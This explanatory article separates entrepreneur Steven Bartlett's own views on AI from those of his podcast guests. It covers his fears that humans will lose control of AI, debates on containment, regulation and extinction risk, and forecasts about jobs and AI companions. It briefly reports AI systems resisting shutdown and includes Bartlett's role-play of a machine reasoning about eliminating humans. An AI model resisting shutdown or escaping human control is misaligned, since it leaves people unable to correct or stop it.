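# Steven Bartlett's views on AI risk, jobs and the future

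## Who is Steven Bartlett, and which statements about AI are his own?

Steven Bartlett is a British entrepreneur and investor who hosts the long-form interview podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Since 2023 he has interviewed several people about artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom expect mass unemployment or catastrophe. He also talks about AI himself, at industry events and as the owner of companies that use it. But much of what circulates under his name comes from his guests or from the titles his team puts on episodes.

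### Career and audience

Bartlett moved from Botswana to Plymouth at age two and left Manchester Metropolitan University after one lecture. In 2014 he and Dominic McGregor founded Social Chain, a social media marketing agency in Manchester. It merged with a German online retailer in 2019. Both founders left in 2020, three years before the merged company filed for insolvency. In 2021 Bartlett joined *Dragons' Den*, the BBC programme on which entrepreneurs pitch to investors, becoming its youngest investor up to then. In 2023 he founded FlightStory, which produces the podcast and has an associated investment fund. His holding company, Steven.com, owns the podcast and his other media businesses.

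The podcast began in September 2017 as an audio diary. Bartlett talked about his own experience for the first five episodes and interviewed his first guest in the sixth. Weekly video episodes began in 2020.

According to FlightStory's press release of 2 November 2026, *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026), on Podnews, the show had 21.3 million YouTube subscribers on 1 November, up from about 14.2 million at the end of December 2025. The channel drew just over 1 billion views in the first ten months of 2026. By 13 November, an Indian podcast, *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani*, had overtaken the show, with 22.1 million subscribers to its 21.9 million, according to Podnews' *Bartlett's crown snatched* (2026).

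Sataua (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Steven Bartlett started 'The Diary of a CEO' with a $100 microphone* that Bartlett forecast about $60 million in revenue for the show in 2026. He expected about $90 million for his wider media company, including the show's $60 million. Both figures are his own projections for a year that still had more than two months left.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Someone can expect AGI soon and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

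Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all people. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still think the risk is far too high.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip would search for flights, compare them and book one, while a simpler chatbot would only suggest some.

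### Telling his views from his guests'

An own-voice statement is one that Bartlett asserts as his own view. Questions, quotations of other people, devil's advocacy, and episode titles and trailers are easy to mistake for own-voice statements.

Bartlett was clearly speaking for himself at an event in Sydney in 2024, where he was the one answering questions and there was no guest whose opinion he might have been voicing. He said he expected AI to transform every industry in the next few years, according to B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the "1% Move"*. This forecast is firm evidence of what he thought. He also told the audience that AI was "maybe the most important thing" and should perhaps have filled the whole session. B&T reports that remark as a joke, so it supports the forecast but would not be enough evidence on its own.

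The most common error is to mistake Bartlett's questions for his opinions, since asking questions is his job. In a transcript on The Singju Post, a site that labels each speaker, Bartlett asks Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, whether the arrival of powerful AI is an emergency. Gawdat answers that he dislikes the word and prefers "urgency". A careless reader could wrongly conclude that both men had declared an emergency. Because a host chooses what to ask and how to phrase it, a question does show that an idea interested Bartlett or that he thought listeners would want it answered. Readers have to look at what he says next to find his opinion.

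When Bartlett quotes someone, what he says next can also show whether he shares the view. In an interview at the 2024 Podcast Movement conference, published by Podcast Business Journal as *Steven Bartlett*, he repeated something he had heard from Sir David Brailsford, formerly of the British cycling team. Brailsford had told him that team members felt they were making progress once they were set to look for tiny improvements. Bartlett made this view his own by explaining what it meant for anyone running a team and describing how he applies it in his own company. When he reads out an AI researcher's warning and asks a guest to respond, he often doesn't add his own view in this way.

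Devil's advocacy is harder to recognise, because a sentence put forward for argument's sake can be worded exactly like a sincere one. Kind (2026), reviewing an episode for Premier Christianity, describes Bartlett "pressing" the Christian apologist Wesley Huff on hell and scripture. Bartlett asks whether he himself is going to hell. He can ask this without believing in hell, by accepting his guest's premise for the length of the exchange. This is a mild case because he is still asking a question, but a host does the same thing when he grants that superintelligence is coming and asks what people will do all day. If Bartlett says he is playing devil's advocate, or argues the reverse a few minutes later, that settles the matter. Otherwise, his sincerity should be treated as uncertain, and the statement is poor support for any claim about his beliefs.

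Treating a statement as Bartlett's own requires a recording or speaker-labelled transcript of him saying it, confirmation that he was asserting it rather than asking, quoting or supposing it, and the date he first said it. Remarks he makes as an interviewee or in his own writing meet these requirements most easily.

The Diary Of A CEO reissues old material, so an episode's release date may not be when Bartlett made his remarks. Its *Most Replayed Moment* (2026) is dated 22 May 2026, but it is an extract from a September 2025 interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Anyone tracking changes in Bartlett's opinions by release date would place those remarks eight months too late. His company has also made podcasts hosted by a virtual version of him, so hearing his voice doesn't prove that he spoke.

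### Why titles are weak evidence

On 12 May 2025 the show released a debate titled *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE*, with the added line "These Jobs Won't Exist In 24 Months!" The debaters were the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein, the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley and Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit. The title does not show which of them, if any, made the forecast, or whether Bartlett agreed with it.

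Seven months later, on 18 December 2025, the same sentence appeared in the title of an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025). Taken literally, the reuse moved the deadline from May 2027 to December 2027. Someone who still held the original forecast would have put the deadline 17 months away by then. The reuse makes far more sense as the work of a team that had found a line people click on.

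Bartlett told Podcast Business Journal how the team finds such lines. When a guest says something interesting, Bartlett presses a trackpad under the studio table, the system saves the words, and the team repeatedly tests them as a possible framing for the conversation. He estimated that the team runs about 400 different tests on each episode before release. He said that an exclamation mark at the end of a title adds 0.2% to the click-through rate, the share of people who click after seeing it. In Sydney he said that the team also runs guests' sentences as Facebook advertisements and uses the best performers for the advertisements' titles and thumbnails. B&T reports him saying that this had raised the advertisements' click-through rate from between 1 and 2% to 20%.

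He defends the practice as a way to reach more people, and says that guessing at titles and thumbnails harms the work. At the conference, he argued that such a guess can make a superb episode fail, and said he had seen clicks vary by 1,900% depending on these choices.

His account leaves titles some value as evidence. The process starts with his thumb, so a guest's sentence that ends up in a title may well be one that caught his attention. He also told the conference that he books guests out of his own curiosity and would give up podcasting if he had to do it for the views. A run of alarming AI titles is therefore reasonable evidence that the subject grips him. But after that first step, sentences are selected for clicks, and nothing in the process he describes tests whether he believes them.

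The episode titles may not reflect what the guests believe. Lee (2026), in *From credibility to clickbait*, interviewed Matt Lakajev, founder of Seven Figure Creators, who argues that endless split testing (showing viewers rival versions and keeping the winner) pushes any show towards fear. His example is an episode with the geopolitical analyst Jiang Xueqin. Its packaging suggested that a third world war had arrived, which Lakajev says Jiang was "not actually saying". This is one commentator's reading of one episode, though it fits the method that Bartlett describes.

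Trailers have the same weakness, and are harder to assess because they contain real speech. The trailer for the Huff episode cuts from Bartlett's question about hell to a flat "Yes". Kind, who watched the full two and a half hours, calls the cut clickbait and found the conversation itself gracious and searching. A clip like this can consist entirely of authentic words and still leave out the qualifications that surrounded them.

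### When summaries swap host and guest

Many websites publish machine-written summaries of podcast episodes, which are also risky because they can mix up the speakers. One summary of the September 2025 episode with computer scientist Yampolskiy swaps host and guest, and so attributes Yampolskiy's predictions to Bartlett.

The error matters because the predictions are extreme. Fortune (2025), which reported on the episode that month, attributes them to Yampolskiy. He holds that no worker is safe from automation and that the technology will inevitably take over people's jobs, which would free 60 to 80 hours of their week. A reader who relied on the swapped summary would rank Bartlett, who was only the interviewer, among the most radical forecasters in the field.

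The misattribution probably happens because automatic transcripts often run two voices together without names, and Bartlett's name is the one most closely associated with any episode of this show. A machine summary can still help locate a passage, but its attribution needs checking against the recording or a transcript that labels the speakers.

Some people writing about the show's health episodes make the same mistake and credit Bartlett with the claim that a ketogenic diet can treat cancer. Ross (2024) reports in *Steven Bartlett podcast Diary of CEO sharing harmful health claims*, for The Independent, that the cancer researcher Thomas Seyfried made that argument to him as a guest in October 2024. The fact-checking charity Full Fact was more careful with another guest. *Doctor makes misleading Covid vaccine claims on Diary of a CEO podcast* reports that Bartlett asked whether fewer people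 would have died without a Covid vaccine and that the doctor Aseem Malhotra answered "Yes", and it corrects the answer. It also notes that the YouTube video opened with a clip of Malhotra calling the vaccine's net effect negative, which was the show's decision, not the guest's.

### Does airtime amount to endorsement?

Those health episodes drew the most serious criticism of the podcast. Ross reports that a BBC World Service investigation in December 2024 found potentially harmful claims in 15 of 23 health-related episodes released between April and November that year, with an average of 14 harmful claims in each of those 15. Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, called the coverage misleading and said it concerned less than 4% of nearly 400 episodes. The company also said that the show offers guests freedom of expression and includes people Bartlett and his team do not necessarily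 agree with.

The two sides compare the fifteen episodes with different totals. Fifteen is a small part of everything the show had published but about two thirds of the health episodes the BBC examined, and the larger share is the relevant one for judging how the show handled health. The company's reply is reasonable on endorsement, however. Interviewing Malhotra does not show that Bartlett shares his opinion of vaccines, just as interviewing Yampolskiy does not show that Bartlett expects near-total unemployment. The reply is weaker on responsibility, because a host can spread a claim widely without believing it. In Apple Podcasts' *Creator Conversations*, the show's team said that it offers guests a space without "editorial oversight" and lets listeners form their own opinion. That is hard to reconcile with a production process in which staff test each episode hundreds of ways and choose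 which sentence viewers encounter first.

The show has since begun to fact-check its guests on screen. In July 2026, a post on Steven Bartlett's website, *The Diary Of A CEO Becomes The World's First Major Podcast*, stated that an independent researcher with a medical PhD had checked every episode since 2025. A later page on the site, *How The Diary Of A CEO Fact-Checks Its Episodes On Screen*, states instead that the researcher checks some episodes, an outside company checks others, and every new one also goes through an AI-assisted review. The later account is more credible. It quotes the show's executive producer as saying in October 2026 that the researcher had covered 71 episodes, fewer than the 87 full-length episodes Podnews lists for the first ten months of 2026 alone.

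Under this system, the team adds on-screen notes to contested claims and cuts claims it judges inaccurate from the audio version. A guest's factual claim that appears without a note has therefore passed some kind of review, but this does not mean Bartlett agrees with it. A checker can compare a statement about a published study with the study, but has no similar way to check a prediction about which jobs will exist in two years.

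## Does he think AI could escape human control or cause extinction?

Bartlett has said he expects people to lose control of AI. In September 2023 he told a guest that he could see no way to stop humans becoming "the less dominant species on this planet". He also takes the risk of extinction seriously, but gave no figure for its likelihood when he discussed it with Mo Gawdat in 2023 or the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in 2025. Expecting a loss of control does not commit him to expecting extinction, because a species can lose its dominance and survive.

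### June 2023: why he called AI an emergency

On 1 June 2023, The Diary of a CEO released Bartlett's interview with Gawdat, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, with "EMERGENCY EPISODE" at the front of the title. Bartlett opened with a disclaimer, calling the interview "probably the most important podcast episode I have ever recorded" and warning that it might upset people. He said he was publishing it anyway because he sincerely believed that avoiding the future people might be heading towards required starting a conversation.

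The disclaimer was also good promotion, as Bartlett went straight on to ask viewers to subscribe. He said the share who hadn't was down from 74% to 69% in two months and that he wanted 50%. Later in the conversation, he admitted that when Gawdat had come on the show earlier to promote *Scary Smart*, his 2021 book about AI, Bartlett had asked his researcher to prepare questions about happiness instead, because he thought nobody cared about AI. He had thought of Gawdat's warnings as science fiction, but by June 2023 he found them "crazy" in their accuracy. The admission makes his change of mind look genuine, although he also said that one reason for returning to the subject was that a lot of people now cared about it.

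Gawdat, who preferred the word "urgency", said that panicking about AI would mean repeating what happened with Covid. Bartlett defended the word "emergency" by arguing that people attend to whatever seems most pressing, so a student whose essay is due next year will spend today with friends. He said companies behave the same way when a new technology threatens them, and that they don't see it coming and change too slowly. He had read in the Harvard Business Review that one of the first things a company's leaders should do is stage a crisis, because otherwise people carry on as before.

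Bartlett asked a small group of people, anonymously, whether they would accept $1,000 if doing so put as much carbon into the air as all private jets emit in a year. Most said they would. He concluded that people would not act on AI until they felt it was an emergency, and he thought campaigners spoke of a "climate emergency" for the same reason.

His examples show that people neglect distant threats, but not that calling something an emergency makes people act. Climate change is a difficult case for his argument because people already call it an emergency, and he said himself that they had not acted fast enough. His argument is also more about persuasion than danger. A manager can stage a crisis in a healthy company, so Bartlett's preference for the word "emergency" is weak evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

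On panic, Bartlett answered that a speaker can't control how listeners react. He said his posts about AI energise some people, confuse some and terrify others, whatever he intends. That is fair, but a speaker can still affect how many people end up terrified, and an "EMERGENCY EPISODE" will probably frighten more of them than a plainer title would. Gawdat eventually accepted the word "emergency", calling the situation "beyond an emergency", but still refused to call for panic. Bartlett ended by telling anxious listeners to put whatever energy they felt to use.

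### Would a machine want to be rid of people?

Gawdat argued that a machine much more intelligent than humans would see killing humans as a stupid solution. It might restrict how people live to protect other species, but it would look for a way to avoid destroying anything. As an analogy, he said that people would protect a village from a tiger by killing the tiger, while nature would put plenty of gazelles on the other side of the village.

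Bartlett responded by pretending to be the machine. In that role, he reasoned that people share the planet with it and are speeding up global warming, which will probably cause an extinction event. That would put the machine at risk too, so it needs to deal with "this human problem". He called this "very logical". Gawdat objected that human behaviour was the cause of the trouble in this story. Bartlett replied that people are "guaranteed to be annoying" because they will always put short-term gain ahead of sustainability.

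Bartlett said he was pretending, so this isn't a forecast. He did assert one of the premises as his own view, that people will not change their behaviour. The weaker premise, for which he offered no argument, is that it would be easier for a machine capable of removing humanity to do so than to fix the climate or protect itself from it. He had also prompted ChatGPT to write a story in which AI made humans extinct, which shows that the idea interested him but isn't evidence that it could happen.

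Some of what Bartlett said about control described other people's views. He proposed going to OpenAI's headquarters and turning off the power, but when Gawdat began to object, Bartlett explained that he was describing what "a lot of people" think.

### His doubts about pausing, taxing and regulating AI

When Gawdat said that the easiest course would be to pause AI development, Bartlett said it didn't sound realistic. To show why, he played the part of a rival media company with shareholders to satisfy. If Gawdat waited, the rival would train AI to replace half its team, make larger profits and then perhaps buy Gawdat's company. Gawdat agreed that this would happen. He had already told Bartlett that nobody would stop AI, because no company or country trusts the others to stop too.

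Gawdat's alternative was a 98% tax on businesses powered by AI, which would slow them down and raise money for people who lost their jobs. Bartlett objected that if Britain did this alone, it would lose the economic benefits and Silicon Valley would "eat all the lunch". He said developers would go wherever tax was low, and that he would go to Dubai himself. He had seen this happen with cryptocurrency, when many of his friends moved their companies to places that didn't tax it. Gawdat admitted he had no complete answer, but said countries that refused to tax AI would eventually run short of resources, because the money would have gone to businesses instead of the public.

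Bartlett also distrusted the people who would write the rules. He said he was "not a big fan" of legislation, and described hearings in which members of the US Congress questioned technology companies without understanding TikTok or WhatsApp. He thought such people might make a significant mistake. He gave the EU's data protection law, GDPR, as an example of good intentions that had left everyone clicking away notices on web pages. Someone could share these concerns and still want better-informed regulation.

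Bartlett proposed no remedy of his own. But when Gawdat finished by wishing for a simple way to stop people abusing the technology, Bartlett said, "I think we'll figure it out." He came away feeling "empowered" and "positively terrified".

### September 2023: why he thought control would fail

He was gloomier three months later in *The Diary of a CEO* episode *Google DeepMind Co-founder* (2023), released on 4 September. His guest was Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and by then ran another, Inflection AI. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* is about "containment", which means keeping a powerful technology under control and limiting who can use it.

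Bartlett's firmest statement of his own view on losing control of AI appears in the transcript in Fireflies.ai's *AI is becoming more dangerous*, where he said he felt "quite scared". He described the fear as logical, not anxious. He thought it was an "inevitable outcome" that humans would become the less dominant species, and he could not work out how anyone would avoid it. This was his view "right now", after several conversations about AI.

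One of Bartlett's reasons was the gap in intelligence. He thought the difference between himself and Pablo, his French bulldog, was relatively small, and asked why something far cleverer would want to interact with him. He said that if he had a child who grew up to be a thousand times more intelligent than him, he would be overestimating his own importance to think he could influence it. Suleyman replied that this depended on how people designed the system and what goal they gave it, and that they should not risk building it unless they were confident it would respect people.

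Bartlett's other reason came from a documentary about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. One of its moves, move 37, looked like a mistake to a professional commentator but turned out to be brilliant. Bartlett then "lost hope" in training AI to do what people want, as one trains a dog. He asked how anyone could control a system that does things people can't anticipate.

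Move 37 is weaker evidence than he suggested because, although it surprised people, it served its designers' goal of winning. A system that worked towards something its designers had not asked for would better support his fear. Yoshua Bengio discussed one such case, AI systems that resist being shut down, in his December 2025 interview, according to the episode summary from The Diary Of A CEO.

Bartlett also compared containing AI to walking a Rottweiler 1,000 times bigger than its owner. Suleyman pointed out that people had contained Rottweilers, tigers and nuclear weapons. But Bartlett thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison. Uranium is expensive and hard to store, and only nine states have the bomb, whereas a child in Russia could download a harmful AI system in his bedroom. Suleyman accepted that such a download would be possible within about five years. He said the task was to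 limit access to the most dangerous systems to as few people as possible.

Most of Bartlett's pessimism rested on incentives. He said that if the United States were cautious about a dangerous use of AI, it would fall behind China or Russia, and that companies faced the same pressure from competitors and shareholders. He imagined being Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister at the time, with an election due within two years and the prospect of an AI industry supposedly worth $15 trillion. He said he would pay "lip service" to safety and do all he could to improve the economic figures. He also told Suleyman that Suleyman himself, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all wanted status and success, and that others in the field had a worse record of doing the right thing.

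All this suggested to Bartlett that containment would not happen until "a tragic event" forced it, and he asked Suleyman whether he was right. Suleyman said that the threat of mutual destruction could also bring countries together, and that nobody should wait for a catastrophe. Bartlett said he couldn't see how someone so smart and well informed could believe that containment would happen. "I didn't say it is possible. I said it must be," Suleyman replied. This was not quite consistent with his earlier answer, "I do think we will," when Bartlett asked whether people would solve the problem. By the end they agreed that the incentives worked against containment, which Suleyman took as a reason to work on it and Bartlett took mainly as a reason to expect failure.

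Suleyman had a better answer than Gawdat on tax. Bartlett again said he would move a heavily taxed AI company to Dubai or Portugal. Suleyman agreed that some companies would leave and that countries would have to coordinate. But he expected the most talented people to stay concentrated in a few big cities for the next ten years or so, and said he had moved to Silicon Valley himself because the best people in AI were there. If he is right, a low tax rate alone would not draw the leading AI companies to Dubai, and the cryptocurrency companies that moved are a poor guide. But Suleyman's own move from London fits Bartlett's earlier worry about Britain losing out to Silicon Valley.

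### June 2025: regulation and a story about an AI leader

Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and now warns about the technology. In The Diary of a CEO's *Godfather of AI*, released on 16 June 2025, he told Bartlett that he often puts the chance of AI wiping people out at 10 to 20%, and called this a gut feeling. Bartlett later suggested that Hinton must privately have a bias towards one outcome, "because there certainly is for me", but didn't say which outcome he himself leaned towards. He added that people casually assume they will always be here, but that everything has an end, as the dinosaurs showed. That sounds pessimistic, but it isn't a prediction.

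He still doubted that regulation would work if only some countries adopted it. He said European rules prevented OpenAI from releasing some new products in Europe as early as in America, which made Europe less productive. When Hinton described advertisements claiming that regulating AI would hurt the United States in its competition with China, Bartlett called that "a plausible argument". He added that the companies would probably say founders and investors would leave countries that "kneecap themselves" with regulation.

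Hinton agreed that regulation could slow a country down, but said that "kneecapping" was a loaded word. He said good rules would let companies profit only by doing things that were useful to society. Bartlett repeated his 2023 point that politicians don't understand the technology, and called their questions to technology executives "quite embarrassing". Hinton did not think this excused inaction. He said politicians already understood, for example, how platforms show people increasingly extreme material, and simply needed to regulate it.

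Bartlett then said that a billionaire friend who knows many of the people building AI had warned him about the leader of one of the world's biggest AI companies. According to the friend, this man privately expects a dystopian world in which people no longer work and have huge amounts of free time, and does not care about the harm. After watching the man's interviews, Bartlett concluded that he was "lying publicly". He said the conversation with his friend had "haunted" him and was part of the reason he discusses AI so often on the podcast. He thought some AI leaders were "a little bit sadistic about power" and liked the idea of being the one who changes the world.

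The story is second-hand, and nobody can check it because Bartlett named neither his friend nor the leader. It is very poor evidence of what anyone running an AI company thinks, though it is good evidence of how Bartlett sees them. It also concerns a world without work, not the end of humanity, and the word "dystopian" may be the friend's or Bartlett's rather than the leader's. Suleyman described a similar future to Bartlett in 2023, in which AI frees people from having to work, and called it "radical abundance".

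The speaker labels in this transcript are not fully reliable, since part of a clip of Musk appears under Hinton's and Bartlett's names. But Bartlett almost certainly told the story, because Hinton responds that he is trying to work out which of three people it is about.

### December 2025: the money behind the race

Bartlett gave a more sympathetic account of AI insiders in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of The Diary of a CEO released on 4 December 2025. His guest was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a leading AI textbook. The transcript has no speaker labels, but Bartlett's remarks are easy to identify where Russell answers them.

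The episode begins with an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. More than 850 people had signed it, including Russell, Hinton and the entrepreneur Richard Branson. The speaker, evidently Bartlett, calls the signatories "you guys", which suggests that he was not one of them, though the phrase is too casual to be conclusive.

Bartlett told Russell that he had spoken privately with people very close to the AI companies. He was shocked that they often knew about the risks but carried on because they felt nothing could be done. They sound trapped, unlike the indifferent man in the billionaire's story. They are also anonymous, but this time Bartlett was describing his own conversations.

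Russell said company leaders had told him much the same, and that they felt unable to leave the race because investors would replace any chief executive who tried. He also noted that leaders of AI companies had signed a public statement in May 2023 that put the extinction risk from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk of extinction as high as 25%. So Bartlett's charge of lying may be true of the man his friend described, but it doesn't fit the industry's leaders in general.

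The outcome felt "quite inevitable" to Bartlett because of the amount of money going into AI, which he said was unlike anything he had seen in his life. Russell estimated that spending on building AGI would reach a trillion dollars the following year, about 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Bartlett said that nobody seemed to be pausing to ask about safety, and that the race seemed to leave no room for it. Russell largely agreed, but said that each company had a safety division. He said some companies took the work more seriously than others, but these divisions could not really block a release.

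Russell said that governments could halt the race until companies showed that their systems were safe, but he was less sure that they would do so in time. The head of one leading AI company had told him that governments would not regulate until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Bartlett had suggested something similar to Suleyman two years earlier.

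## What does he expect AI to do to jobs and human connection?

Bartlett expects AI to take over many office tasks and people to want more events and services that bring them together in person. He has conceded that this kind of work employs far fewer people than office jobs. In 2023 he doubted that listeners would keep needing human podcasters like him, but by August 2025 he thought they would still want them for some things.

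### Creativity and the Drake songs

In the June 2023 episode of The Diary of a CEO, Gawdat said ChatGPT repeated the best of what people had already written and could not yet produce anything new. Bartlett wondered whether people were deluding themselves about creativity. To him, creativity meant combining a few things he knew "in new and interesting ways", and he thought ChatGPT was perfectly capable of that.

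Bartlett had asked ChatGPT for something paradoxical but true that nobody had said before. One answer was that you find what you are looking for as soon as you stop looking. He searched for ChatGPT's sayings online and couldn't find them. He also mentioned Midjourney, which makes images from written descriptions. It could produce a Polaroid of Elon Musk driving a cab in 1944 New York, and Bartlett thought it did so as an artist would, by merging references.

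The experiment proves less than Bartlett concluded. The idea that things turn up once you stop looking is familiar folk wisdom, even if the wording is new. A person also did some of the creative work in both examples. Somebody thought of putting Musk in a 1940s cab, and Bartlett decided which sayings were wonderful. Gawdat quickly agreed with him and defined creativity as finding a good solution that nobody has tried, but this definition doesn't specify who judges whether the solution is good.

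Bartlett was more enthusiastic about two songs that imitated the rapper Drake's voice with AI. He called them "bangers", kept playing them and thought they were as good as the real thing. Other people dismissed the songs because Drake hadn't made them. Bartlett cared about whether the music moved him, and whether he would have loved it if nobody had told him it wasn't Drake. He applied the same reasoning to concerts after hearing about an ABBA show in London that he understood to use holograms. If a hologram of Drake looked real and had more energy than Drake, he saw no need for Drake to be there. He could pay less, or stay at home and wear a headset.

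Bartlett enjoyed the songs, but they used a voice that millions of people already loved, and he didn't say who had written them. The ABBA show also relies on an audience that has known the band for decades. A hit by a synthetic singer with no famous person behind it would be better evidence that listeners can do without human artists.

### The record shop and the podcast host

Bartlett then applied the argument to his own work, using a story he had heard from a friend. The chief executive of a record store said that people would always come because they love music. Bartlett pointed out that they did love music, but not travelling for an hour in the rain to get a plastic disc. He thought that podcast listeners were probably coming for information, and asked whether they would still need him and Gawdat once a much smarter machine could supply it.

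The analogy works well for some of what a podcast provides. Someone who wants to know how a mortgage works has no more reason to be loyal to a host than a music lover had to be loyal to a shop. It is also a good warning against the executive's mistake of assuming that people who loved the product must love his way of selling it.

But a song is the same on a disc or a phone, so customers gave up nothing they cared about when they stopped going to the shop. An interview depends on who asks the questions, because a guest may tell a host he trusts something he would not tell a stranger. Musicians also survived the decline of record shops, so if Bartlett is like the musicians, the story suggests that listeners will still want him and will find him in some more convenient way. His gloomier conclusion also depends on the Drake argument, that a machine can replace the performer as well as the shop.

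Gawdat expected a small market for human work to survive. He compared it to the market for handmade cars, which some people still buy although nearly everyone else buys mass-produced ones. He thought that in five years one or two people might buy his next book because a human had written it.

Bartlett had moved closer to this position by 4 August 2025, when The Diary of a CEO released *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* He said he had gone "back and forward" on whether AI would make all podcasts, but had decided that people would still want lived experience, such as hearing how someone they admire coped with a divorce. He thought AI might erode news, straight facts and perhaps history, although personality counted for something even there.

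This is a better account than the record-shop story because it separates two things listeners want, information and personal experience. An AI can explain divorce law without having been through a divorce. Bartlett still hesitated, saying he questioned himself because the conclusion suited him. He asked viewers to comment on whether they would listen to an AI or to his show, and said he wasn't convinced they would keep tuning in to him. The show gained millions of subscribers in 2026, so they have kept tuning in so far.

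### AI companions

Gawdat argued in 2023 that human connection was the one thing AI would leave to people in the medium term. Bartlett was less confident. He described a robot that could do the housework, run errands, offer sympathy and have sex with its owner, and could be programmed never to disagree. He found this "terrifying" but could see why people would want one, because they were working longer and finding it harder to meet someone. He also thought it "kind of sounds nice".

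He then said, "obviously, I think this is a terrible idea," but he still expected such machines to be very disruptive to human connection. To explain the demand, he mentioned people saying that "the bottom 50 percent of men" hadn't had sex in a year. He gave no source and didn't say how the men were ranked, so the figure can't be used to measure loneliness.

That morning he had read about an American influencer who had made an AI clone of herself. Men sent it voice notes on the messaging app Telegram and paid for replies in her voice, and she reportedly earned just over $70,000 in the first week. Bartlett didn't blame her for making money from it, but he was annoyed by her claim that the clone would help with loneliness. He said people should not pretend it was a cure.

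Gawdat said "Not yet," and thought that some people would come to prefer artificial relationships. He compared the alternatives to forms of transport. Someone who can't take a car can take an Uber, the tube or a bike, and a bike is better than walking. Bartlett asked whether this was really sad or only felt sad.

He never explained why companions were a terrible idea, and his view of the Drake songs makes that harder to explain. If a song is good because it moves the listener, a lonely man could say that his companion comforts him and that nothing else matters. Bartlett could answer that a listener wants to feel something, while a lonely person wants somebody to care about him, and a program that never disagrees may only imitate caring. The influencer's earnings show that men would pay for the clone, but not that it left them less lonely.

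Bartlett accepts some uses of synthetic voices to comfort people. Shortly before this exchange, he had shown Gawdat a WhatsApp service he had made that sends people meditations and sleep stories in imitations of famous voices. He played one in the voice of the entrepreneur Gary Vaynerchuk and made clear that Vaynerchuk hadn't recorded it. Perhaps this didn't trouble him because a sleep story isn't presented as a relationship.

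### Which jobs would go, and what would replace them?

The May 2025 debate on AI agents on The Diary Of A CEO is poor evidence of Bartlett's own forecast. In its summary of the episode, Shortform says "experts like Weinstein and Bartlett" predict a massive wave of job losses, but it quotes nothing from Bartlett to that effect. In the show notes, the podcast promises that the three guests will explain why AI threatens half of the global workforce. This advertises the guests' arguments, and a threatened job may change without disappearing.

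Bartlett gave examples from his own life in his conversation with Gawdat that August. Gawdat called the idea that technology would create enough new jobs "absolute crap". He said his start-up, Emma Love, consisted of himself, two colleagues and a lot of AI systems, and would once have needed 350 developers.

Bartlett answered with the history of coal. As he told it, people feared for the coal industry when coal became cheaper, but railways found new uses for it and the industry boomed. He said there might be fewer jobs for software developers, but "everything's going to be software". He was describing the Jevons paradox, though he couldn't remember its name. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worth burning for more purposes.

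The paradox gives a stronger reason to expect more software than to expect more jobs for programmers, because extra demand helps programmers only while making software still takes their labour. If AI does nearly all the work, people could use ten times as much software and still employ fewer people to write it.

Gawdat challenged Bartlett to name one job that AI or a robot could not do. Bartlett chose his girlfriend's business, Bali Breathwork, which takes groups of women on retreats. He predicted "a huge surge" in everything to do with human connection, including festivals and community events. This is his clearest forecast about work, though he gave no date or number.

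Gawdat soon challenged this prediction. He asked how many such jobs there were compared with accounting, and Bartlett admitted that it was a much smaller share. Gawdat then asked who bought the retreats, and Bartlett said it was probably accountants. If those customers lose their salaries, they can't pay for retreats, however much they want company. The surge therefore depends on most people keeping their jobs or getting money from somewhere else.

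Bartlett raised the prospect of new jobs several times, often only to put a familiar objection to his guest. Once he introduced it as what "a lot of people will be shouting". He gave his own view when he described his three assistants. He said that AI agents might soon book his flights and arrange his meetings, and that he had been trying a friend's scheduling tool. But his dog was ill, and he needed someone to look after it and find out what was wrong. He expected all three assistants to keep their jobs but do different work.

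Gawdat accepted that their work would change but asked whether Bartlett would still need three people, or only two. Using made-up numbers, he described a call centre that cut its staff from 2,000 to 1,800 by letting AI handle the first part of each call. In that example the job survives, but some of the people doing it lose theirs. Bartlett asked whether those 200 would find other roles, and Gawdat said he didn't know what the roles would be. A wealthy employer with a sick dog can easily find new tasks for an assistant, but a call centre trying to save money has less reason to find them for its staff.

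Gawdat's timing deserves some scepticism. In 2023 he expected governments to be furloughing workers because of AI within a year, which did not happen. In August 2025 he forecast losses of 10 to 50% in particular occupations, such as software development and graphic design. He returned on 1 June 2026 in The Diary of a CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026). According to the episode's description, 30% of jobs would disappear by 2027, at most 19 months later. That claim is broader because it covers all jobs, and neither forecast is Bartlett's.

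### Who gains, and would people be happy without work?

Bartlett expected people with money to have an advantage. When Gawdat said in August 2025 that building things no longer took much money, Bartlett replied that for the next few years, building something exceptional would still cost more than building something bad, so whoever had the capital would win. He also said that most new AI products run on systems owned by a few companies. He pays one of those companies whenever his own AI application uses its model.

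He guessed that nearly all these products ran on OpenAI's models. Gawdat corrected him, and Bartlett then cited figures putting ChatGPT's market share at about 79%. But those figures counted visits that chatbots send to websites, so they don't show whose model a dating app or an email tool runs on. His broader point, that a handful of companies collect money from many others, doesn't depend on the 79% figure.

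They discussed universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as one remedy. Bartlett explained the term to listeners without saying whether he favoured it. Gawdat feared that the owners of the machines would come to see recipients as a cost and pay them less and less.

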